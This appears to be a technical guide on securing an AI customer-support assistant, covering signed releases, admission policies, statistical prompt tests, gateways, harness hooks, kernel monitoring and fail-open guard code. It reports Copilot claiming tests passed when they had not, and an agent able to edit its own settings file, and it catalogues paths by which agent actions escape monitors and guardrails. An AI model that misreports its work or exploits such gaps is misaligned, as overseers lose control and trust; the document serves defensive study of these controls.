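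Dependency scanners compare the exact versions of outside libraries with databases of known vulnerabilities, so they miss flaws that nobody has reported. A package with no known flaws at release may have one days later, so the shop also has to rescan releases that are already running. Model files need scanning too, because some formats can run code when a program loads them. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers scan acquired models for malicious content before use, and suggest that they consider safer file formats.

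Both scanners would pass a prompt that tells the assistant to refund anyone who asks politely.

### Prompts and settings as versioned artefacts

A team may keep its prompts outside the repository, in a database or on a vendor's web page where a product manager can edit them live. This is convenient, but it means that the wording about refunds can change without a pull request, a test or a record. The remedy is to keep everything that shapes the assistant's behaviour in versioned files, so that the same gates cover all of it. (The product manager can keep the web page if it opens a pull request in the background.)

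| Artefact | What a change to it could do | What a rule can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Lead the assistant to offer refunds it used to refuse | A reviewer approved this exact text, and the limit in it matches the configuration |
| Model version | Alter the response to an unchanged prompt | The version is a fixed, dated one on an approved list |
| Tool permissions | Give the assistant a new way to spend money or read data | Every tool is on the list for this assistant, and the refund limit is at most 100 euros |
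| Guard settings | Let through tickets that the guard model used to stop | The threshold is no looser than the agreed value, and an error leads to refusal |

A release is one combination of these artefacts. A file called a manifest can list each artefact with its *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one character changes. The behavioural tests should run on the whole combination, because a prompt that worked with one model may not work with its replacement. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can seem harmless at full precision and behave differently after *quantisation*, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. A team that runs a quantised model should therefore test that version.

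### Refusing whatever skipped the pipeline

A protected branch controls only what enters the main branch. An engineer with production credentials could still build a package on her laptop and start it directly in production.

To close this route, the build server computes the hash of the finished package and signs that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this package and that nobody has altered it since. The server also signs a provenance record containing the same hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions. This signed record is an *attestation*, a signed statement that a particular program ran or a particular step was completed. The scans and the prompt tests can each issue one too.

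SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that defines levels of trust for such records. The first build level requires provenance to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the signing key to be kept out of reach of the build's own steps, so that a malicious library can't forge the record during the build. Sigstore, a set of signing tools, can guard against key theft by replacing the long-lived private key with a certificate that expires within minutes and names the person or pipeline that requested it. It also adds the signature to a public log, where the shop can look for signatures it did not make.

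Models often consist of many large files. The model-signing format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) uses one signature over a list of every file's hash, so verification fails if someone swaps a single file. Batzolis and colleagues write that many models still circulate without any integrity check because no signing standard is in wide use. A shop that rents its model over the internet has no files to verify. It can only request a dated version and trust the provider to run it.

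A signature is enforced only if a program refuses to proceed without it. In production, the deployment platform does this through an *admission* check, which runs before the platform starts any package. The shop can write the conditions as *policy as code*, meaning machine-readable security rules that software evaluates automatically. Open Policy Agent is a common engine for this. The policy might look like this.

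```
allow(release):
    require release.signer == "release-pipeline"
    require release.provenance.repository == "shop/support-assistant"
    require release.provenance.branch == "main"
    require release.provenance.hash == hash(release)

    for check in [review, secret_scan, dependency_scan, prompt_tests]:
        require passed(check, release) or valid_exception(check, release)

    require release.refund_limit <= 100
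    require release.guard.on_error == "refuse"

valid_exception(check, release):
    e = find_signed_exception(check, hash(release))
    return e exists
       and e.approvers include a release manager and a security engineer
       and release.author is not among e.approvers
       and now < e.expires
```

Here `require` blocks the release if the condition is false or a value is missing. The review and the two scans covered the commit, the prompt tests covered the package, and the provenance record connects the two. The package from the laptop fails on the first line. Because the policy is a program, the shop can test it, for instance by submitting an unsigned package every night and raising an alarm if the policy ever accepts it.

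The admission check covers only what passes through it. If the running assistant fetches its prompt from a database, the signature on the package doesn't cover that prompt, and someone with access to the database can still change it. The assistant should load the prompt from the package or verify the prompt's hash on every fetch. Anyone who can change the platform's own settings can also switch admission off. A valid signature shows only that the pipeline approved a release, and the pipeline can approve an unsafe one if an intruder controls it or the tests are poor. The signature also doesn't show that the guard model inspected a particular ticket after release, which takes a different kind of proof.

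### Testing behaviour with a fixed set of prompts

Of the policy's four checks, only the prompt tests run the assistant. The shop collects hostile tickets, in which a customer tries to get something they shouldn't have, and ordinary ones about late parcels and broken kettles. Before each release, the pipeline runs the assistant on all of them with a dummy payment provider. The hostile tickets measure harm, but the ordinary ones are also needed because an assistant that refused every request would pass every hostile test.

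Grading should rely on rules where possible. For example, a rule can check whether the assistant requested a refund of 400 euros by reading one field in a tool call. Judging whether a reply was courteous takes a person or a second model, and the shop may prefer to treat that judgment as advisory.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run of a test proves little. An assistant that gives in to a certain ticket 20% of the time will pass a single run 80% of the time, but it will pass ten runs in a row only about 11% of the time. The gate therefore needs repeated runs and a threshold that the shop sets beforehand.

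Suppose the assistant passes all 300 hostile tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For *p* = 1% this comes to 4.9%, so an assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass the whole set less than one time in twenty. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If no test fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so getting it below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. Even a 1% failure rate is a risk when a customer can try again, which is one reason to have the refund gate as well.

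Requiring zero failures also blocks good releases. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% bound, would fail the 300-test gate 26% of the time. The engineer will then be tempted to rerun the tests, and if she may do so until they pass, the calculation no longer holds. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The shop could instead run 473 tests and allow one failure, which keeps the 1% bound and raises the better assistant's chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

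The 300 tests must also be independent, so running 30 tickets ten times each isn't enough. The repeats show how reliably the assistant handles those 30 tickets, but provide little evidence about other tickets. The sample contains only 30 tickets, so the bound on the share of tickets that can cause a failure is about 9.5%. That figure assumes the shop drew the 30 at random from the tickets it will receive.

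An attacker searches for an input that works rather than trying inputs at random, so a bound on the average failure rate does not limit the worst case. For example, OpenAI's paid attackers got past a model that had a perfect score on a fixed test. Passing a fixed test is good evidence that a change has not broken something that used to work, but weak evidence of security. The test set should grow whenever someone finds a new attack.

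The bound also applies only to the model that the shop tested. Some providers offer a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without a commit, and no repository gate will run. Requesting a dated version avoids most of this until the provider retires that version. The shop still can't inspect what runs behind the name, so it should repeat the tests on a schedule and be ready to switch off refunds if the tests start to fail.

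### How often developers merge past failing checks

A gate isn't enforced if people routinely override it. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*. They collected 9,427 closed pull requests written by Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The requests came from 1,391 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each, up to August 2025. Developers had accepted 6,819 of the requests.

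The researchers scored each developer by the share of a project's pull requests that developer had written or reviewed. They classed those above the 80th percentile as core developers and the rest as peripheral. When comparing checks, they kept only accepted pull requests in which the same person had given the agent its task and merged the result.

| State of the checks at the merge | Peripheral developers (5,319 requests) | Core developers (1,018 requests) |
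| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Checks passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Checks failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |

In one case, Copilot reported that all tests were passing when they weren't. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

On these figures, missing checks were about as common as failed ones among peripheral developers. A stricter rule about failed checks would not have affected the 19.1% with missing checks, which needed a rule requiring checks to run. This finding is useful whatever explains the difference between the groups.

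The figures do not measure how often gates were overridden, because Cynthia and colleagues did not separate required checks from advisory ones. A merge with a failed check may have broken no rule. Their method also counts a result as a failure unless every check reported success, so a harmless skipped check would count the same as a broken test. The columns add up to only 82.2% and 78.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the remainder.

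The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret, partly because the researchers report no significance test for it. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference in missing checks if the requests were independent, but they may not be, because a minority of peripheral developers made a large share of them. Core developers also merged more of their accepted requests into the main branch (85.8% against 77.8%), and side branches often have fewer checks. This could explain part of the gap even if no one was careless.

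Existing research does little to fill these gaps. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) mapped 21 studies from 2024 to mid-2026 that used language models for security work, from planning to monitoring. Only two dealt with deployment, and both were about diagnosing or tuning pipelines. One covered about 1.07 million pipeline runs at ByteDance and reported over 98% precision in finding the cause of a failure. Large-scale research on real pipelines is therefore feasible, but finding why a pipeline failed doesn't show whether somebody released the software anyway.

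In their survey, Chitraju and Pritom found little work on the supply chain, provenance verification, secrets management or *infrastructure as code* (files that define servers and networks). They excluded studies in which a language model played no substantial part, so the survey would not include research on ordinary signing and admission checks. The gap they describe concerns language models used as security tools, not security checks on the models.

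### Emergency exceptions

A release gate sometimes blocks an urgent repair. For example, if an assistant starts revealing other customers' addresses while the test server is down, the gate blocks even a one-line fix.

Often the shop needs no exception, because the platform can return to the previous release, which has already passed, provided that it doesn't have the same fault. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, states that operators should be able to restore a known good state. Staff can also have a switch that turns off refunds or order lookups. Using it needs no approval because it only removes permissions.

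If a new release is the only option, the policy above allows an exception. A release manager and a security engineer must both sign it, and neither may be the author of the change. The exception waives one check for one hash, so nobody can use it for a second package, and it expires after a set time, such as 24 hours. The refund limit has no exception clause, so anyone who wants to release an assistant with a limit of 400 euros must change the policy through a separate pull request, which has its own reviewers.

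Admission runs only when a package starts, so a package that is already running will continue after its exception expires. The shop needs a scheduled job that applies the policy to everything in production, and it needs to decide what happens when a package fails. Shutting down the assistant after 24 hours might cause more trouble than the missing test, but an alert that nobody has to answer makes the exception permanent. A reasonable compromise is to leave the assistant running without its refund tool until the test has passed.

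The record should name the check, the hash, the reason, both approvers and the expiry time, and be kept in a log that neither approver can edit. The shop can also use the log to track how many releases skip a check. If 12 of 400 releases in a year go out without the prompt tests, those tests cover 97% of releases. An employee who wants to avoid the tests will try to get an exception.

Published requirements on waivers are less specific. Under the framework that Booth and colleagues supplement, organisations should justify relaxing or waiving any security requirement. ETSI requires operators that use poorly documented or poorly secured models or components to be able to justify the choice in writing, and to assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. Neither document sets an expiry time for these decisions.

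### What NIST, ETSI and OWASP require

The July 2024 NIST document adds material on AI models to version 1.1 of the agency's Secure Software Development Framework. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point for a risk-based approach, not a checklist. It covers developing models and integrating them into other software but excludes deployment and operation, so it does not cover the admission check.

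ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, uses more binding language and distinguishes "shall" from "should". The current version, 2.1.1, dates from December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

| Subject | Booth and colleagues | ETSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of files | Give only authorised people and tools access to code, configuration and model weights | Organisations shall track, authenticate, version and secure their assets |
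| Integrity | Provide hashes or signatures for models, and signatures for changes to them | Developers shall publish hashes for model components that they share |
| Provenance | Track it for models, their components and the pipelines that built them | Developers shall document where public training data came from |
| Tests | Test all models, and retest after retraining or new data sources | Developers shall test before release and operators before deployment; developers should retest after major updates |

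ETSI also requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers the management of prompts over their lifetime, but it only recommends logging changes to the system prompt. The standard does not require a failed test to stop a release, so the shop could release a new prompt that failed its test and still meet the requirement to have tested it. Booth and colleagues go slightly further in one respect, since they include a task in which automated tools "confirm and enforce" that a design meets its security requirements. They also suggest that developers consider automating tests within the pipeline.

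OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, whose latest stable version is 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement is meant to be testable by an auditor, and OWASP advises teams to build the requirements into their pipelines. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar targets. The support assistant talks to customers and spends money, so it belongs at level 2 or above.

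The third chapter covers changes to models. An earlier draft, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, gives its aim as keeping unauthorised or unsafe modifications out of production. The Japanese translation of a draft, *C03 モデルライフサイクル管理と変更管理*, contains a requirement very close to the admission policy above. An authorised party must sign every model artefact, including configuration, adapters and safety models. The platform must verify the signature at deployment and again on loading, and block anything unsigned or altered. The draft put this requirement at level 1, so it would apply even to a low-risk internal tool, though the wording and level may differ in version 1.0.

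## Where must runtime checks sit to see everything?

The admission check finishes before the first customer sends a message. After that, the shop relies on checks inside the running service, and each one can inspect only what passes through the point where it sits.

Developers mostly choose among four positions. A *library* is code that the application calls to check text. An *AI gateway* is a proxy through which an organisation routes its traffic to models or tools. A *hook* is a point where the harness runs extra code, such as just before each tool call. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system, which handles every file access, network connection and new process on the machine.

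| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | Whatever the application passes to it, with full context | Every call that the developers forgot to wrap | Any engineer who can change the application |
| AI gateway | The text of requests and replies routed through it | Traffic that takes another route | The gateway's administrators, and anyone who can point the application elsewhere |
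| Hook in the harness | The name and arguments of each tool call | What a program does once the harness has started it | Whoever controls the harness's settings |
| Kernel | Files, connections and processes | The meaning of an action, and anything that happens only in memory | The machine's administrator |

### A library inside the application

A library can use information that isn't available at the other positions, such as which customer has logged in, and it takes an afternoon to install. But its coverage depends on where developers call it, and its defaults can be surprising.

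OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes such checks. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop splits its assistant into one agent that reads tickets, one that looks up orders and one that writes replies, the courier's note enters through the second, so the input check never runs on it. Developers can also attach checks to individual tools, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that these work only on tools the developers define as functions. These checks don't run on the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer.

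By default, the JavaScript toolkit starts the input check and the model together to save time, so the model may run a tool before the check finishes. The shop should use the setting that makes the model wait, because its assistant can issue refunds. OpenAI also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is where the refund gate sits.

A developer can remove the library by deleting one line. A release gate could detect that, but not an analyst's script in another repository that calls the model provider directly.

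### One ticket through a gateway

A gateway moves the check from the application into a separate program that several applications can share. Here is the path of a ticket about a late kettle.

1. **Authentication.** The assistant presents a credential that is valid only at the gateway. The gateway looks up which application this is and which rules apply to it. A request without a valid credential ends here.
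2. **Input check.** The gateway extracts the text and runs its rules or its guard model on it. If the verdict is a refusal, the provider never receives the ticket.
3. **Model call.** The gateway adds the provider's key and forwards the request.
4. **Output check.** The reply comes back to the gateway, which checks it before anyone else can read it.
5. **Delivery.** The gateway passes the reply, or a refusal, to the assistant.
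6. **Log.** The gateway records the request, both verdicts and the outcome under one identifier.

Cloudflare, a network company, sells a gateway that works much like this. According to Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, it sends each prompt to Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and attaches the event number of the original request to the evaluation, so an investigator can match the result to the conversation that caused it. The customer can choose to block or only flag text in each category of harm, so the check stops text only in the categories set to block.

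If the assistant has to look up the order, the reply in step 4 is a tool call. The tool's result goes to the model in a new request, so one ticket may go through these steps several times. A gateway for model traffic reads the proposed tool call as text but cannot control what the harness then does. To control that, the shop needs another gateway in front of the tools, or one product that does both jobs.

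### How a gateway becomes compulsory

So far, applications can bypass the gateway, because its address is only a line in a configuration file. To make it compulsory, operators give the model providers' keys only to the gateway and block every other route out of the network.

Anthropic's guide to deploying its coding agent securely recommends keeping credentials outside the agent's environment. The agent sends requests without a key, and a proxy adds the key before forwarding them. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, does this for agents on a developer's machine. The agent's environment contains only a placeholder, which a proxy on the host replaces with the real key. An organization that adopts this arrangement should also cancel its old provider keys, since copies may remain on laptops and in forgotten scripts, and store the new ones only in the gateway.

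Controlling the keys is not enough by itself, because an employee can open a private account with a provider and use that key instead, or send customer data to a service that needs no key. The network has to block these requests. In the cloud set-up Anthropic describes, the agent runs in a private part of the network with no connection to the internet, and a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. A stricter version gives the agent a virtual machine with no external network interface, only a channel to the proxy on the host.

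Many programs read a standard setting that tells them to send web traffic through a proxy, but some ignore it, so a firewall is also needed. The web-request function in Node.js, a common platform for JavaScript programs, ignores the setting by default. A firewall makes such a program's direct connection fail, so an engineer has to fix the configuration. Otherwise the program would bypass the proxy and nobody would notice.

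A proxy can't necessarily read the traffic routed through it. The gateway can read model calls that the assistant addresses to it, but other encrypted traffic passes through a general proxy in a tunnel whose contents the proxy can't read. The proxy can check the destination against a list of permitted hosts, but this check relies on a host name supplied by the program making the connection, which may be false. To read the contents, the proxy must decrypt and re-encrypt them, and every machine behind it must trust its certificate. The list of permitted hosts should be short in any case, because the agent can send data to any host on it.

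A provider can also enforce the check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) explains that a customer can write an access rule that makes Bedrock reject any model call that doesn't name the required set of checks. This also catches the analyst's forgotten script, as long as the script uses the company's AWS account and the rule applies to it. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automated audit that looks for access policies without this requirement.

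AWS has since added central enforcement. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how a company's main account can apply one set of checks to every Bedrock call in all its other accounts. The administrator can choose to check everything or only the parts of a prompt that the caller has tagged. The second option saves money but lets each development team decide what gets checked.

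AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a draft for its European cloud, tells administrators to set the option for tags to "ignore" so that teams can't use tags to avoid the check. However, the sample policy printed with that instruction sets it to "honor". Anyone who copies the sample leaves this bypass open, while the console lists the checks as enforced. Administrators must also repeat the set-up in every region where the company wants enforcement.

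### Content that passes through unread

Even a gateway that all traffic must pass through checks only the parts it is configured to check. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, from the open-source gateway agentgateway, describes a default that checks the system prompt, messages and tool results but not the arguments of tool calls. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a competing gateway, describes a default that checks the model's input but not its output. Neither default is unreasonable, but operators need to know which one their gateway uses.

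Retrieved documents and tool results need the most care, because McCauley and colleagues found that many models follow instructions in them more readily than they should. A check that reads only the customer's latest message misses the courier's note. Reading the whole request closes this gap, but the harness resends the conversation at every step, so the guard model rereads the same returns policy each time. The gateway could skip text it has already approved, but only if it recognises that text by its hash and not by a label that the application supplies.

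Cached answers can bypass the output check. Cloudflare's gateway, like many others, can store replies and reuse them. If the check runs only when the model is called, a stored answer reaches the customer without being checked again. It may have passed months ago, under rules that the shop has since tightened. The shop can either check every answer on delivery, whatever its source, or discard stored answers whenever the rules change. The cache must also keep each customer's answers separate, because an answer that is harmless to show the customer who owns order 1182 could reveal an address to anyone else.

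When a system retries a request or switches to a substitute model, the output of every attempt needs its own check. agentgateway's configuration lists checks under each model, and its example uses one entry that matches all models. If a team replaces that entry with separate ones and forgets to include checks for the substitute model, that model's output will go unchecked. This happens only during an outage, when the team is unlikely to notice.

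Images escape text checks more simply. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* states that its checks read the web address of an image in a reply but don't fetch the image. They also skip replies from model types they don't recognise. Portkey, another gateway vendor, runs checks only on the kinds of request it can extract text from. A customer's photograph of a broken kettle may contain writing that the shop's model can read but its check can't. The shop can extract the writing and check it, use a checker that accepts images, or refuse photographs. It should also block every kind of request it doesn't use. Under Bedrock's central enforcement, a call to a model that doesn't support the checks fails with an error instead of going through unchecked.

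### How long to hold a streamed reply

Customers dislike waiting, so most chat services *stream* a reply, showing each piece as the model produces it. An output check must then either delay the text or let customers read it before the check finishes.

Suppose the model writes a reply of 1,200 characters at 200 characters per second. Each check takes half a second, which is about what Cloudflare reports for its guard model, and the gateway runs one check at a time.

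| Method | First text appears | Last text appears | Checks | Unchecked text the customer may see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the whole reply | 6.5 s | 6.5 s | 1 | None |
| Hold pieces of 200 characters | 1.5 s | 6.5 s | 6 | None |
| Hold pieces of 50 characters | 0.75 s | 12.25 s | 24 | None |
| Send at once, check pieces of 200 characters afterwards | At once | 6 s | 6 | Up to 300 characters |

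Very small pieces slow the whole reply, because the model produces one every quarter of a second and each check takes half a second. Running the checks in parallel would remove the queue, but the shop would still pay for 24 of them. In the last row, by the time the verdict on a bad piece arrives, the customer has seen all 200 of its characters and another 100, which is more than enough to include someone's postal address.

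Products offer all of these methods. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each piece until the scan finishes, and a faster mode that sends text immediately and blocks only what follows a bad piece. The faster mode can't mask personal data because the data has already been sent. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives 50 characters as the default interval between checks. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes holding the whole reply as the default and recommends it where compliance is critical. F5, a network security vendor, also collects the entire stream on some routes and returns it in one piece.

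Whether Cloudflare's gateway can block a streamed reply depends on which of its addresses the application calls. At one address, the gateway holds the reply, checks it and then delivers it whole. At the other, it streams the reply to the user, then evaluates it and logs the result, even if the operator has chosen to block. An engineer who switches from the first address to the second for an unrelated reason would therefore disable blocking for streamed replies.

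Short pieces also make the check less accurate. A phone number may begin in one piece and end in the next, and 50 characters give a guard model little context for what the sentence is about. Checking the new piece together with the reply so far helps with both problems, but the checks get longer as the reply grows.

Tool calls can arrive in the stream too. The gateway from LangWatch, a monitoring company, doesn't check the parts of a stream that carry them. This is tolerable if something else checks each call before it runs, but it would be a serious gap if the shop believed its output check covered refunds.

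### A hook before each tool call

The harness is a natural place for that other check, since it carries out the tool calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can run before nearly every call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the hook, which can deny the call. The same hooks run when a subordinate agent makes the call, so splitting the work among several agents doesn't reduce coverage, although it does for the library's input check.

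Who can switch off a hook depends on where it is defined. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code could edit its own settings file in its most permissive mode, so a hook defined in that file is a weak control. Administrators can instead define hooks in managed settings. According to Anthropic, user and project settings can't override these hooks, and the switch that disables all hooks affects them only if it is set in managed settings. The protection still depends on the agent having no permission to write to the location where the machine stores those settings.

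A hook can also fail to run because of how its filter is written. For example, a filter meant to cover every tool on a server called "memory" must end in a wildcard. The server's name alone is treated as the exact name of a tool and matches nothing, so the hook never runs. Anthropic describes filters on shell commands as "best-effort" and advises using the permission system for firm prohibitions. Operators should therefore test each hook with a call that it must refuse.

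Filters on tool calls also cannot check what a command does after it starts. If the agent asks to run the project's test script, the hook checks only that command, which looks harmless. The script may then open files and contact other machines without producing another tool call.

### What the kernel sees

The script can't open a file or a connection without going through the kernel. On Linux, a mechanism called *eBPF* lets an administrator attach small programs to these operations to record them or, in some cases, stop them. This works for a tool, a script or a program started by the script, and none of them has to be written to support it.

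The record might show that a process opened a certain file and then connected to the payment provider's address, but not whether the refund was for 40 euros or 400, which customer wrote the ticket, or which tool call led to these actions. It also includes activity from every other program on the machine. The kernel is therefore a good place to enforce a rule such as "this process may connect only to the gateway", but it is poorly suited to enforcing the refund limit. An administrator, or an agent running with an administrator's rights, can also remove the eBPF programs.

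### guardscope: comparing a control's records with the kernel's

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight placements for controls. For each pair, they determined whether the control would check the action, whether something outside the policy, such as a firewall, would prevent it, or whether it would take effect without either. The following summary counts the entries in their table to show how much these positions miss.

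| Placement | Paths checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network exits blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Permissions in the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
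| Permissions in the harness plus an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from reasoning about the designs, not from tests. They count kinds of path, not how often an agent uses each one. The gateways in the table sit in front of tools. A proxy that handles only model traffic counts as no control, because it can't observe actions being carried out.

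Runtime checks placed anywhere short of the kernel miss five paths. An operator can narrow or close most of these paths without a kernel monitor by restricting what the agent can use.

| Uncovered path | What an operator can do |
| --- | --- |
| A tool's own code inside the harness opens files or connections directly | Restrict the files and network addresses available to the whole harness |
| A helper program on the same machine acts or passes traffic on | Run the agent where it can reach no such helper |
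| The agent hands a job to a scheduler or a similar service | Withhold access to those services |
| A process keeps running after its tool call has ended | End all remaining processes when the call returns |
| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | Turn this feature off, or require approval for each request |

The remedies are ordinary system administration, and the paper doesn't test them.

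Toyoda and colleagues then measured part of the table. Their software fed 15 fixed actions into Pi, a real agent harness, without a language model, so that each run was the same. Each control under test kept its own record of decisions, and a separate eBPF sensor, which no control could alter, recorded activity in the kernel. An action in the sensor's record without a matching decision had escaped the control. When a control recorded a refusal, the software checked that the sensor had recorded no trace of the action.

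The comparison guards against a mistake any operator could make, which is assuming that a control is already enforcing its policy because it has started. Before each run, the software submitted an action that the policy forbade and proceeded only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. The shop could run the same test whenever it restarts its gateway.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, over HTTP or to local tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or used the network directly.

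| Control in the runs | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTTP gateway | Checked those over HTTP | Checked none |
| HTTP gateway with other exits blocked | Checked those over HTTP | Two prevented |
| The same, with local tool servers behind it | Checked all | Two prevented |
| The three harness placements | Checked all | Checked none |
| ActPlane, a kernel control | Checked none | Checked seven |

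The gateway in these runs came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The HTTP gateway gave the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, so at least that result doesn't depend on Pi's quirks.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. Five paths escape everything below the kernel, and the runs tested only one of these, direct operations by the harness. Only argument supports the other four and every entry that depends on the set-up. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussion with two language models, and it may be incomplete.

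The kernel's figure of 13 out of 15 paths needs the most caution, because no product in the study came close to demonstrating it. The paper states that the runs confirmed the table for every placement, but the table marks both kinds of tool call as checked at the kernel, and ActPlane checked no tool calls of either kind. Toyoda and colleagues explain that the table gives an upper bound for the position, while a real product covers only the operations it monitors. ActPlane also missed one network message because it doesn't monitor that type, and it failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers mention.

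The paper also argues that combining controls below the kernel adds information but not coverage. This holds for the five uncovered paths. Elsewhere, the table suggests that combining them does add coverage, because blocked exits prevent the direct network connections that permissions in the harness miss. Combining harness and kernel controls looks better still. The harness controls checked all seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. But nobody ran them together, and the study didn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

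For refunds, the shop can avoid most of this counting by storing the payment provider's credential only in the refund gate. But deleting a file or sending a customer's address to a stranger requires no credential, only access to the disk or the network, so the shop has to work through the paths to these harms one by one.

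## What happens when a check fails or its verdict is ignored?

A check in the right place works only if it finishes and the program acts on its verdict. Suppose the shop adds a guard model that reads each ticket and the proposed refund before the request reaches the refund gate, and the guard's server is overloaded and doesn't respond. If the shop's program then lets the refund through, the check *fails open*, and if the program refuses the refund, the check *fails closed*.

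A program fails open when it responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, according to MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. MITRE says developers usually choose this design to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. Developers also write programs that fail open unintentionally.

### One error handler, four approvals

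This function looks reasonable at first sight:

```
may_refund(ticket, refund):
    try:
        policy = load_policy("refunds")
        reply  = ask_guard(policy, ticket, refund, timeout = 2 seconds)
        if reply == "DENY":
            return DENY
    on any error:
        log("guard problem")
    return ALLOW
```

It handles four common failures as follows.

| What goes wrong | What the function does |
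| --- | --- |
| The guard takes longer than two seconds | The timeout raises an error, the handler logs it, and the last line approves the refund |
| The guard answers "Denied." | The text is not exactly "DENY", so the last line approves the refund |
| The policy file is missing and loads as empty text | The guard has no rule to apply and will probably find nothing wrong |
| The refund has no order number and the program throws an exception | The handler logs it, and the last line approves the refund |

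The repair is to approve only after an explicit approval:

```
may_refund(ticket, refund):
    try:
        policy = load_policy("refunds")
        if policy is missing or empty:
            return DENY("no policy")
        reply = ask_guard(policy, ticket, refund, timeout = 2 seconds)
        if reply == "ALLOW":
            return ALLOW
        if reply == "DENY":
            return DENY("guard refused")
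        return DENY("unreadable verdict")
    on timeout:
        return DENY("timeout")
    on any other error:
        return DENY("error")
```

This is Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, applied to errors. The reasons in brackets help the shop tell a broken guard from a dishonest customer. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a gate for robots that a language model controls, also returns a reason with each refusal. It warns that if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's unchecked command.

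Gemini CLI contains a real example of the first function, an optional policy check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five of the check's six exit paths allow the call. An empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request all lead to approval. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if they received an error, but the policy check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

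STORM, a program that writes encyclopaedia-style articles, only partly guards against a failed check. It asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic if the request throws an exception. But it treats any reply that doesn't start with "No" as approval, including a lowercase "no".

Reading the verdict can also go wrong in subtler ways. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) measured a guard model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the words for safe and unsafe. It first measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything, because the guard produces two line breaks before its verdict and the probabilities were read one position too early. The method now also checks that the two words together have nearly all of the probability, and treats anything else as a format failure. The error affected only a measurement, but in a running service it would have stopped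 the guard from blocking anything.

### Verdicts that nobody acts on

A program can also receive a clear refusal and ignore it. Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that checks the model's clicks. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, the engine refused the click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read its decision.

Operators sometimes choose this behaviour deliberately. TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, offers three settings.

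| Setting | The check finds a violation | The check breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce but ignore on error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry advises customers to start with the audit setting, which shows what the check would have blocked, and tighten it later. This is a sensible way to find false alarms before they affect anyone, but a team can leave the check on this setting for months and never enforce it.

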